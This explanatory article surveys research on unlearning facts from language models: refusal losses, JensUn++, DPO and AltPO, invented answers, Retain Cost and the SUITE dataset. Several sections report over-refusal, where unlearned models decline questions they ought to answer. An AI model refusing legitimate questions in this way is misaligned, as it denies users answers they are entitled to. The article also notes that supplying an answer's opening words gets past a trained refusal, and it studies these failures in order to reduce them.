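Supervised refusal training computes the loss only on contexts made up of the question and the refusal so far. These contexts never include part of the original answer, so if the model is given the question and the start of that answer, what it writes next may hardly change.

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a question about what genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The original answer was "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and the new target answer is a refusal that starts with "I".

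| Next token | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| "I", right after the question | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| "Carmen", right after the question | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| "Historical", after "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of" | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The loss on the first refusal token has dropped from 6.9 to 0.001, and the gradient on its logit has shrunk to a thousandth of its initial size. If the other refusal tokens are just as probable, training has effectively stopped. The complete original answer is now about 1,900 times less likely than before, but almost all of that reduction comes from its first word. Anyone who gets the model past that word, for example by supplying the start of the sentence, will still get "Historical" 88% of the time.

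This helps explain why rejection tuning did so much worse on RWKU's fill-in-the-blank sentences than on direct questions. These sentences supply most of the words around the fact, and the model only has to complete them.

This probably also explains much of the method's poor forget quality on TOFU. The true and false answers in the truth ratio usually begin with the same words, so making "Carmen" an unlikely first word lowers both probabilities by the same factor. The ratio between them barely changes, and the test still detects that the model once learned the true answer.

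Peleg and colleagues observed a similar failure when they trained a model to refuse directly after each question about the Challenger disaster. They continued until the training loss fell below 0.000001. By that measure the model had learned its task almost perfectly, yet it still revealed 48% of the facts under some form of question. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence rather than cross-entropy, but both losses stop improving once the refusal is certain.

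### JensUn: a bounded loss

JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, addresses the large early push. It replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ by measuring how far each lies from their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The refusal target is "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. If each word counts as one token, an answer of five tokens gets the target "No idea No idea No". At each position, one distribution gives the target token a probability of one and the other is the model's own prediction. If the model gives the target token probability $q$, the divergence works out to

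$$\log 2+\tfrac12\big[q\log q-(1+q)\log(1+q)\big]$$

This is zero when $q$ is one, and log 2, or about 0.69, when $q$ is zero. Cross-entropy is also zero when $q$ is one, but it grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero.

Singh and colleagues derive the size of the gradient for both losses, summing the absolute push over all logits. It is $2(1-q)$ for cross-entropy and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A few values show the difference:

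| Probability $q$ of the refusal token | Cross-entropy loss | Its gradient | Jensen–Shannon loss | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.00 | 0.689 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 0.526 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.216 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

The choice between cross-entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the forget loss matters most at the start of training. JensUn's retain loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current model and a frozen copy of the original on retain examples. The two models are identical before the first step, so the retain gradient is zero. With a cross-entropy forget loss, the forget gradient is close to its maximum at this point, and no retain gradient counteracts it. With a Jensen–Shannon forget loss, both gradients start near zero and grow together.

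The disadvantage is that an extremely unlikely refusal token gets almost no gradient, about 0.00001 at a probability of one in a million. This is a good reason to choose a refusal to which the model already assigns a reasonable probability.

Singh and colleagues compared the two losses on 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on each question and five paraphrases of it. For the cross-entropy version, they used KL divergence to the same repeated target, which amounts to the plain refusal loss, and added a KL retain loss.

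| Version | Facts still known | Correct on retain questions | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Plain refusal loss | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

The win rate measures how often a judge prefers the unlearned model's replies to general requests, with ties counting half. The plain loss was almost as good as JensUn at forgetting in this test, even with many paraphrases, so its blind spot doesn't always matter. JensUn mainly did better at preserving the model's other abilities. Another refusal target, "Don't know that", also led to complete forgetting, with a win rate of 0.44.

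Continuing to train after the model had forgotten the facts also helped. With JensUn, the model had completely forgotten them after about 100 steps, but its performance on retain questions, which had declined over the first 50 steps, took until about step 175 to recover.

JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea No idea No", which users wouldn't want from a chatbot. Singh and colleagues suggest filtering the output and showing users a more coherent refusal, but the model doesn't always follow the target closely enough for this to work. When Peleg and colleagues asked their JensUn model about Britney Spears, it began with "No" but continued with "doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani", naming the band No Doubt instead of refusing.

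### JensUn++: training from inside the answer

JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues developed in the same research group, keeps the Jensen–Shannon divergence for both losses. It replaces "No idea" with the model's own refusal, preceded by "Unfortunately,", and no longer repeats the target to match the length of the original answer. The other changes concern where in the reply the model learns to refuse, how much each token counts, and how strong the forget loss is relative to the retain loss.

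The first of these changes, stochastic prefix-mixing, addresses the blind spot by starting the training example with a random number of tokens from the original answer and then switching to the refusal. Half the time this number is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise, the probability of each length is proportional to one divided by that length, so shorter openings are more likely. For a four-token answer, the probabilities of including one, two, three or four tokens are 0.24, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06.

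Suppose the original answer about Carmen Montenegro is "She writes historical fiction", each word is one token, and training happens to include the first two words of the answer. The mixed sequence is then "She writes Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information". The table shows what the model learns to predict at each position.

| Position | Text so far, after the question | Original next word | Training target | Weight |
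|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | She | Unfortunately, | 0.50 |
| 2 | She | writes | Unfortunately, | 0.056 |
| 3 | She writes | historical | Unfortunately, | 0.056 |
| 4 | She writes Unfortunately, | | I | 0.056 |
| 5 | She writes Unfortunately, I | | am | 0.056 |
| 6–10 | the same text, growing by one word at a time | | unable, to, verify, this, information | 0.056 each |

At position 3, the original model would have revealed the genre. The plain loss never trains the model at this position, but this method trains it to break off and refuse there. "She" and "writes" appear only as context, so the model never learns to produce them. The target is also "Unfortunately," at positions 1 and 2, so one example teaches the model to start refusing from three points.

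The first token gets half of the total weight, and the remaining tokens share the other half equally, so in this example the first token counts nine times as much as any other. It gets more weight because a model that starts with "She" will be continuing an answer rather than a refusal, and may never use what it learned about completing the refusal. Peleg and colleagues use the same weights in the retain loss, where a wrong first token can also derail the whole reply.

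JensUn++ also rescales the forget loss during training. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the forget loss $L_f$ and the retain loss $L_r$ with respect to the logits. The combined loss is

$$\lambda_f\,\alpha\,L_f+\lambda_r\,L_r,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a gradient and ε, set to 0.00001, prevents division by zero. If the forget gradient has length 0.5 and the retain gradient 0.01, as might happen early on, α is about 0.02 and shrinks the forget gradient to match. If the lengths later become 0.001 and 0.02, α is about 20 and enlarges it. The fixed weights then determine the balance. For Llama these were 0.33 for forgetting and 1 for retaining, so the forget loss pulls on the logits about a third as hard as the retain loss throughout. Because the method uses gradients at the logits, it needs no additional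 backward pass through the model.

If this rule applied from the first step, training would never begin. The model is still identical to the original, so the retain gradient is zero, α is zero, and the forget loss would vanish. Peleg and colleagues rescale only when both losses exceed 0.00001, so the forget loss applies at full strength until the model has started to change.

They tested the components by removing them one at a time, using Llama-3.2-3B and the Challenger facts:

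- Without prefix-mixing, 48% of the facts remained recoverable, compared with none for the full method. Accuracy on retain questions was almost the same in both cases, at about 50.5%.
- With mixed sequences but no training targets inside the original answer, the model still forgot everything, but retain accuracy slipped to 48.8%. The switch from answer to refusal seems to do the forgetting, while the extra targets may help to protect other knowledge.
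- Without rescaling, the model failed to forget at the usual learning rate. It succeeded at a rate about 13 times higher, with a retain accuracy of 49.8%.

Prefix-mixing clearly made the largest difference, but a refusal can generalize without it. Peleg and colleagues also trained a model on the same data with the older JensUn, which has no prefix-mixing, at a somewhat higher learning rate, and again none of these 25 facts were recoverable. Retain accuracy was 49.1%, close to the 50.5% with JensUn++. On this topic, the clearer gain from JensUn++ was that the model declined in a proper sentence.

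## Refusals and invented answers in preference training

DPO can train a model toward a refusal, as supervised refusal training does, and away from the original answer, as NPO does. The developer uses a refusal as the preferred answer and the original answer as the dispreferred one. Some researchers think an invented answer is better than a refusal as the preferred answer.

### What the combined loss does

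Let $y^{\text{ref}}$ be the refusal target and $y$ the original answer to question $x$. Two quantities describe how far training has moved each of them from its starting probability:

$$a=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)},\qquad b=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Both are zero at the start. With the scaling used by Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, the DPO loss is

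$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta(a-b)\big)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta(a-b)}\big)$$

Setting $a$ to zero gives back the NPO loss. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Effect of a training step | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised refusal training | Raises $\log\pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)$ | 1 |
| NPO | Lowers $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | $2/(1+e^{-\beta b})$ |
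| DPO with a refusal | Does both | $2/(1+e^{\beta(a-b)})$ |

DPO pushes down the probability of every token in the original answer $y$, while supervised refusal training never trains on those tokens. In the Carmen Montenegro example, supervised training had practically stopped once the first refusal token was 1,000 times more likely and the original answer 1,900 times less likely. If nothing else had changed, $a$ would be 6.9 and $b$ would be −7.5. With β = 0.1, DPO would still have a weight of 0.38 at that point, and part of its push would lower the probability of "Historical", the word that states the fact.

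Forget quality scores on TOFU are consistent with this. On the ten-author split, Mekala and colleagues measured 0.18 for IdkPO, their name for DPO with "I don't know" answers. Fan and colleagues had measured less than 0.00000001 for supervised refusal training on the same split, also with Llama-2-7B-chat. The two groups tuned their methods separately, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. On the newer Llama-3.2-3B, IdkPO scored only 0.009 with twenty authors, which fails the test.

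### A falling loss without a refusal

The DPO loss depends only on the gap $a-b$. Suppose that the refusal target starts with a log-probability of −12 and the original answer with −1, and that β is 0.1. Three very different models then have the same loss:

| | Refusal's log-probability | Original answer's log-probability | Gap $a-b$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −12 | −1 | 0 | 13.9 |
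| Refusal rises, answer falls | −2 | −11 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Only the answer falls | −12 | −21 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Both fall | −22 | −31 | 20 | 2.5 |

The model in the second row gives this refusal about 14% of the time. The model in the last row almost never gives either the refusal or the original answer. Instead, it almost always gives replies that appear nowhere in the training data.

Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03. Much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". But in other runs, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes", the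 opposite of the preferred answer. In a larger experiment, they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly, so that training it to make one less likely also makes the other less likely. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred answer. If so, "I don't know" and a sentence about an author's father should make a fairly safe pair, while an invented answer that copies the original sentence and changes one detail should be riskier. This is only a guess, because they also found that overlap in wording is a poor predictor of displacement.

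Unlearning with refusals can go wrong in a way that resembles displacement. When Mekala and colleagues asked their IdkPO model what Elvin Mammadov's father did for a living, it replied "hh alloof. hopefully." They also had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply to a forget-set question was coherent and consistent with the question, and polite refusals were acceptable. All of IdkPO's replies passed when it had two authors to forget, but only 65% passed when it had twenty. They attribute the failures to the refusals, which are the same for every question and so unlike the model's usual answers that learning them takes large changes to the weights. Displacement would also explain the result, but they do not report how likely the refusals became.

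Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) still chose this loss as their main method in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, because they expected a preference for "I don't know" to discourage invented answers and suit a deployed model better. They translated TOFU into four more languages and unlearned two authors at a time from Qwen2.5-7B. When they taught, unlearned and tested the facts in English, the score for correct answers fell from 93 to 3 out of 100.

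### Inventing a replacement

Counterfactual tuning is as old as refusal training. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, wanted Llama-2-7B to behave as if it had never read the Harry Potter books. They rejected gradient ascent because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. Penalizing "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" would damage the model's ability to complete ordinary introductions. A model penalized for naming "Ron" as Harry's best friend would also probably switch to "Hermione".

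They instead looked for a generic next word at each position in the books, and found it in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books and see which words became more likely. If $v_{\text{base}}$ holds the original model's logits and $v_{\text{reinf}}$ those of the copy, the generic logits are

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{base}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinf}}-v_{\text{base}})$$

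with α set to 5. Suppose that "Ron" has a logit of 9 in the original model and 10 in the copy, while "a" has 6 in both. The generic logit for "Ron" is 9 − 5 = 4, so "a" becomes the training target.

This fails when the original model already gives "Ron" such a high probability that more training barely changes the prediction. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggest neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They combined the original model's predictions on the substituted text with the formula, then fine-tuned the model on the original text with the generic words as targets.

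The fine-tuning took about one GPU hour. The model's familiarity score for the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and its scores on standard benchmarks dropped by two or three points at most. Asked to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the model named "a talking cat and a dragon". But it still recognized the word "Mudblood", and when asked for famous fictional schools, it attributed Hogwarts to a "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich think the books' distinctive names made the task easier and expect more trouble with non-fiction.

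The replacements are inconsistent with each other. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that the model attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to a Chris Moriarty in one reply and denied in another that a Harry Potter series exists.

Mekala and colleagues propose AltPO, which uses invented answers in DPO. They give the model a question with its original answer and ask for another version with "alternate plausible facts". In one TOFU answer, Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. The invented replacements for the pair include a florist and a chef, and a dentist and a financial advisor. AltPO trains the model to prefer each of five such versions over the original, and a cross-entropy loss on retain examples protects other knowledge.

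When the model had to forget twenty authors, AltPO reached a forget quality of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for NPO and 0.37 for IdkPO. The judge accepted 86% of AltPO's replies. Training on the invented answers without making the original answers less likely gave a forget quality below 0.00000000001. Supervised refusal training has the same weakness, so making the original answers less likely seems to matter more for this score than the choice of replacement.

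### The case for inventing

Training a model to give invented answers, like training it to refuse, lets the developer control what it outputs. But the model doesn't practise declining, so it shouldn't start to decline questions it ought to answer. Invented answers also keep the form of a normal reply, so Mekala and colleagues expect learning them to require smaller changes to the weights.

Invented answers are also closer than refusals to what a retrained model would produce. In one example from *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, a model that had never seen the data about a TOFU author was asked which of his books showed his father's influence as a radiologist. It made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". The same paper raises a privacy objection to refusals. If a model answers questions about most people but gives a set refusal for a few, anyone can work out who asked to be removed.

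With real people, the risk is again that the model will confidently state a falsehood. Mekala and colleagues recognize this, and use several invented answers per question partly so that the model won't be sure of any of them. A developer could then filter out low-confidence replies. But the probability the model assigned to its own replies fell only from 0.87 with one invented answer to 0.78 with five, so the false replies would still be hard to filter out. Mekala and colleagues don't take a position on whether a model should refuse or guess after unlearning.

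### RWKU+ and Retain Cost

Ye and colleagues tested all these choices side by side on RWKU's 200 public figures, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their extended benchmark, RWKU+, adds a measure called Retain Cost:

$$C_r=\frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

Here $\Delta_f$ is the fall in accuracy on forget-set questions and $\Delta_r$ the fall on retain-set questions. Supervised refusal training lowered Llama's forget accuracy from 0.923 to 0.517, a fall of 0.406, and its retain accuracy by 0.179. Its Retain Cost is 0.179 / 0.406 = 0.44, so retain accuracy fell by 0.44 points for every point that forget accuracy fell.

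| Method | Llama: forget | Llama: retain | Llama: cost | Mistral: forget | Mistral: retain | Mistral: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.923 | 0.921 | | 0.799 | 0.825 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.51 |
| Supervised refusal | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.58 |
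| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.71 |
| DPO with invented answers | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 |

The last row shows plain fine-tuning on invented passages about the person, with no training against the original facts. On both models, this destroyed more of the knowledge to be kept than of the knowledge to be forgotten. The ranking is nearly the same on Mistral, where NPO and supervised refusal training swap places with a difference of 0.01. The 0.54 for DPO with refusals on Llama looks slightly off, since the reported accuracies would give 0.49, but the correction would not change the ranking.

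DPO with refusals does worse here than supervised refusal training on both models, so the extra push against the original answer did not help overall. It was also the slowest method, taking around 37 minutes per person compared with 2 minutes for supervised refusal training. Ye and colleagues attribute most of the performance that refusal-trained models lose on retained data to the models refusing direct questions that they should answer.

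The result for AltPO is harder to interpret because Ye and colleagues don't report whether their run included the retain loss. Mekala and colleagues had already noted that Jin and colleagues' version of DPO made models invent facts about people outside the forget set, and they added the retain loss to prevent this. On TOFU, it kept model utility at its original 0.62.

### Why inventions do more damage

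One explanation from Ye and colleagues is that invented training texts contradict each other. If a model writes each passage about Stephen King separately, one may give his birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. Some conflicts are harder to spot, such as when separate changes to details about his father and grandfather make the family tree impossible.

They also checked whether training on such texts pushes the weights in opposite directions. For each pair of passages, they computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was negative for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person, compared with nearly half of pairs of invented passages.

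To remove the conflicts, they extracted a person's attributes, such as birthplace and education, and replaced them all at once with a consistent false set. A language model then wrote 500 passages from this profile, and a program rejected any that departed from it. The average similarity rose to 0.694, and almost no pairs had negative similarity.

Llama's forget accuracy was 0.376 after counterfactual tuning on the consistent passages and 0.488 after tuning on the conflicting ones, while retain accuracy was about the same (0.566 and 0.572). Relative to the original model's accuracies in the main comparison, using consistent passages reduced Retain Cost from about 0.80 to 0.65, still well above the 0.44 for supervised refusal training. The conflicting passages had a Retain Cost of 1.30 in the main experiment, compared with 0.80 here, so other differences between the two set-ups mattered at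 least as much as the conflicts.

Ye and colleagues also conclude that even a few conflicting passages spoil the result, because forget accuracy stayed near 0.5 until they removed all of them. But retain accuracy was highest, at 0.634, when 10% of the passages still conflicted.

AltPO's results complicate this explanation because its five answers per question are designed to contradict each other. Mekala and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.06 with one invented answer and 0.74 with five. The two findings are compatible if contradictions make a model less certain about the forgotten fact, which improves forget quality, but also disturb weights it needs for other facts, which worsens Retain Cost.

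The other explanation is what Ye and colleagues call hallucination spillover. A model that practises stating falsehoods about one person may become more inclined to state them about everything. They measured this with HaluEval, a set of user queries and ChatGPT replies that people have labelled for invented content. The scores are the share of cases without hallucination:

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
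|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Supervised refusal | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| DPO with invented answers | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |

All three methods that train on invented answers lowered the HaluEval score on both models, usually by a lot. Some of the gains from refusal training on Llama may reflect over-refusal, which Ye and colleagues suspect raises HaluEval scores. On Mistral, DPO with refusals lowered the score by 0.104, almost as much as counterfactual tuning did.

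Making the invented answers consistent might not fix this, since they would still be false. Ye and colleagues consider spillover a more serious side effect than over-refusal for a deployed model. They argue that a developer can correct some over-refusal by fine-tuning on unrelated knowledge, whereas even small gains in truthfulness take a lot of training.

### What Retain Cost leaves out

Like the word-overlap scores, accuracy credits refusals, false claims and gibberish equally on forget-set questions. On retain-set questions, it penalizes an unnecessary refusal as much as a false answer, although a user can at least recognize the refusal and look elsewhere.

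Gradient ascent benefits most from this. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), it cut Llama 3.2's score on RWKU forget questions from 39.7 to 1.6, but perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict, rose from 12.9 to 976. Its low Retain Cost therefore doesn't make it the best choice for a chatbot. *Replay What Matters* (2026) scores how natural the replies to forget-set questions are, separately from forgetting and retention.

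Retain Cost also compares methods that forgot different amounts. Suppose a method loses 0.10 of retain accuracy while forget accuracy falls by 0.40, then loses another 0.30 while forget accuracy falls by a further 0.20. Its Retain Cost is 0.25 if training stops at the first point and 0.67 if it continues to the second, so a developer could improve the score by forgetting less. On Llama, AltPO reduced forget accuracy to 0.281 and supervised refusal training reduced it only to 0.517, so their Retain Costs of 0.61 and 0.44 are hard to compare.

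The comparison is fairer on Mistral, where three of the methods scored within 0.02 of each other on the forget set. Retain accuracy was 0.574 after supervised refusal training, 0.455 after AltPO and 0.371 after DPO with invented answers. With forgetting nearly equal, the invented answers still lowered retain accuracy more than the refusals did.

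## Teaching a model which questions to refuse

Ye and colleagues attributed most of the drop in their refusal-trained models' retain accuracy to over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it should still answer.

Refusal training can teach a model to refuse too much because every question in the forget set is paired with a refusal. Suppose a developer trains a model on 300 such questions about Stephen King. The model could fit this data perfectly by refusing whenever it sees his name, but also by refusing all questions about novelists, all short questions that begin with "Where did", or all questions. The loss on the forget set is equally low in each case, so that set doesn't favor the intended rule. The developer can exclude the other rules only by including questions that the model should answer. Questions about capital cities would teach the model not to refuse everything, but they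 would do little to stop it refusing questions about other novelists.

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) observed refusals spreading in this way on TOFU's ten-author split. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to refuse questions about the ten authors and added a cross-entropy loss on the retain answers. The model's ROUGE score on retain questions fell at almost the same rate as its score on forget questions because it refused most of both, although the probability of the original answers hardly changed.

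The two findings are compatible because refusal training can work almost entirely through the first word of the reply. The researchers averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in the original answer, each given the correct tokens before it, so a change to the first token has little effect on the result. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and refusal training cuts only the first token's probability to 0.001, the average falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

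### A retain loss that targets refusals

Cross-entropy on the retain answers does oppose refusals to some extent, since a more likely first word of the answer leaves less probability for the first word of a refusal. But it doesn't single refusals out. Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual retain losses only maintain the original answer and need a counterpart that holds the refusal down. Their answer-preservation loss does both. For a retain question $x$ with original answer $y$ and a refusal $y^{\text{ref}}$ drawn from the same pool as the refusal targets, it is

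$$\ell_{\text{AP}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This resembles DPO with the roles reversed. The original answer is now the preferred one and the refusal the dispreferred one, and there is no reference model. Its gradient is

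$$\nabla_\theta\ell_{\text{AP}}=W\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big),\qquad W=\frac{1}{1+\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y^{\text{ref}}\mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Training descends this gradient, so each step makes the refusal less likely and the answer more likely. The weight W grows as the refusal gains on the answer. With β = 0.1, for example:

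| State of the model on a retain question | Answer's log-probability | Refusal's log-probability | Weight W | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −1 | −12 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Refusal has caught up | −6 | −6 | 0.50 | 6.9 |
| Refusal has taken over | −11 | −2 | 0.71 | 12.4 |

The correction is almost three times as strong in the last row as in the first. A larger β would make the difference sharper.

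Yuan and colleagues also tested the loss on facts about real people. The targets were 20 people Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned a lot about. They used another 20 people for the retain loss and a third group of 20 to measure utility. Forget efficacy is one minus the average of several scores on the forget set, so higher is better. MMLU, in the last column, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

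| Version | Utility on other people | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Supervised refusal, cross-entropy retain loss | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| DPO with refusals, cross-entropy retain loss | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Supervised refusal, answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The utility score is a harmonic mean, which drops to zero if any component does, so a model can score 0.00 and still answer some questions correctly. Still, the researchers report that the versions with the older retain losses handled questions about the people to be remembered almost like questions about the people to be forgotten. Answer preservation fixed most of this without weakening the forgetting.

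The last column shows how easily a developer could miss the problem. All three unlearned versions scored about the same on MMLU, which is multiple choice. On TriviaQA, which requires a written answer, they lost between a third and four fifths of their score. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because TriviaQA's short questions look like those in the forget set. If so, the models had learned to treat the form of a question as a cue for refusing, and a retain set of questions about people only partly corrected this.

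A harder test with repeated requests showed the same dependence on the retain set. The researchers unlearned 20 TOFU authors at a time, nine times in a row, and used the remaining authors as the retain set. By the end only 20 authors remained, and model utility had dropped to nearly zero. The model still answered questions about those 20 well, but it did poorly on real authors and general facts, which the retain loss had never covered. Yuan and colleagues think a small retain set soon becomes too easy. Once its answers are far more likely than refusals, W is close to zero and the loss stops restraining the model anywhere. Most of the decline disappeared when they kept the retain set at 2,000 examples by adding unrelated ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

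### Training data that marks the boundary

A retain loss can't protect a kind of question that the retain set doesn't represent. Peleg and colleagues therefore built SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), a dataset for training and testing that shows a model in detail where refusing should stop. It covers four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. In the last two, the model should forget one part of a person's life and keep the rest, a difficulty that RWKU doesn't pose.

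For each topic, the forget set contains 25 facts, and the questions approach each fact from different directions:

- A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An indirect question leaves the name out and describes the topic instead, for example as "the disaster of January 1986".

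Indirect questions appear only in the test, so a model can't learn to refuse them by rote. Every question comes in 15 variants, ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. One language model wrote the training variants and another wrote the test variants, so that the model being tested can't pass by recognizing a writing style.

The retain set takes away the false cues one by one:

| Type of retain question | Example for the Challenger disaster | False rule that it excludes |
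|---|---|---|
| Nearest semantic tier | The year of the Challenger shuttle's first flight | Refuse everything about the shuttle |
| More distant tiers | The Columbia disaster, other accidents, other space missions | Refuse everything on similar topics |
| Syntactic control | How many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres | Refuse questions of this form |
| Lexical control | The depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench | Refuse whenever this word appears |
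| General knowledge | The year of Julius Caesar's assassination | Refuse everything |

The 16 semantic tiers are ordered by distance from the topic, and training never uses the five most distant. Peleg and colleagues also pair examples during training. For instance, they match a fill-in-the-blank forget question with a fill-in-the-blank retain question, so the model can't use the format as a cue for refusing. Pairing improved every method they tried.

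To find out how much the additional data matters, they trained the same methods on a reduced version with only direct forget questions and retain questions on related topics. Llama-3.2-3B, unlearned on the Challenger disaster, then answered the following percentages of retain questions correctly:

| Version, trained on the reduced data | Nearest tier | Syntactic control | Lexical control |
|---|---|---|---|
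| Original model | 44 | 36 | 70 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| NPO | 16 | 26 | 58 |
| JensUn | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 36 | 70 |

JensUn++ could no longer answer any question about the shuttle itself, although neither the form of a question nor the word "Challenger" alone made it refuse. Nothing in the reduced data could teach it to refuse questions about the shuttle's destruction but answer those about its first flight. With the older JensUn, the "No idea" target also affected answers to unrelated questions. For example, its answer to the question about repeated letters in "Challenger" began "No double".

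Training on the full data also helped most methods forget. The share of facts still recoverable fell from 96% to 12% for NPO and from 92% to 36% for PDU, a suppression method that treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. It stayed at 100% for RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which steers the model's internal activations on forget-set text in a random direction. After training on the full data, direct questions recovered only 8% of the facts from the RMU model, but reverse questions recovered 96%.

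A likely reason is that RMU was responding to the name itself. Peleg and colleagues noticed that, with the reduced data, it reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but ignored the lowercase "challenger". A reverse question about the shuttle doesn't contain the name, so it doesn't trigger the method. Relying on the name causes both under-forgetting and over-forgetting, since the model will also do badly on questions about the Challenger Deep.

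Using the full data instead of the reduced data raised accuracy on retain questions from 45.7% to 49.1% for JensUn and from 47.1% to 50.5% for JensUn++, but NPO's accuracy fell from 40.8% to 39.8%.

The most demanding test was to unlearn all four topics one after another, since later training can bring back knowledge that the model seemed to have lost. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over the topics:

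| Version | Facts still recoverable | Correct on all retain questions | Correct on nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| NPO | 29% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| PDU | 33% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| JensUn | 14% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

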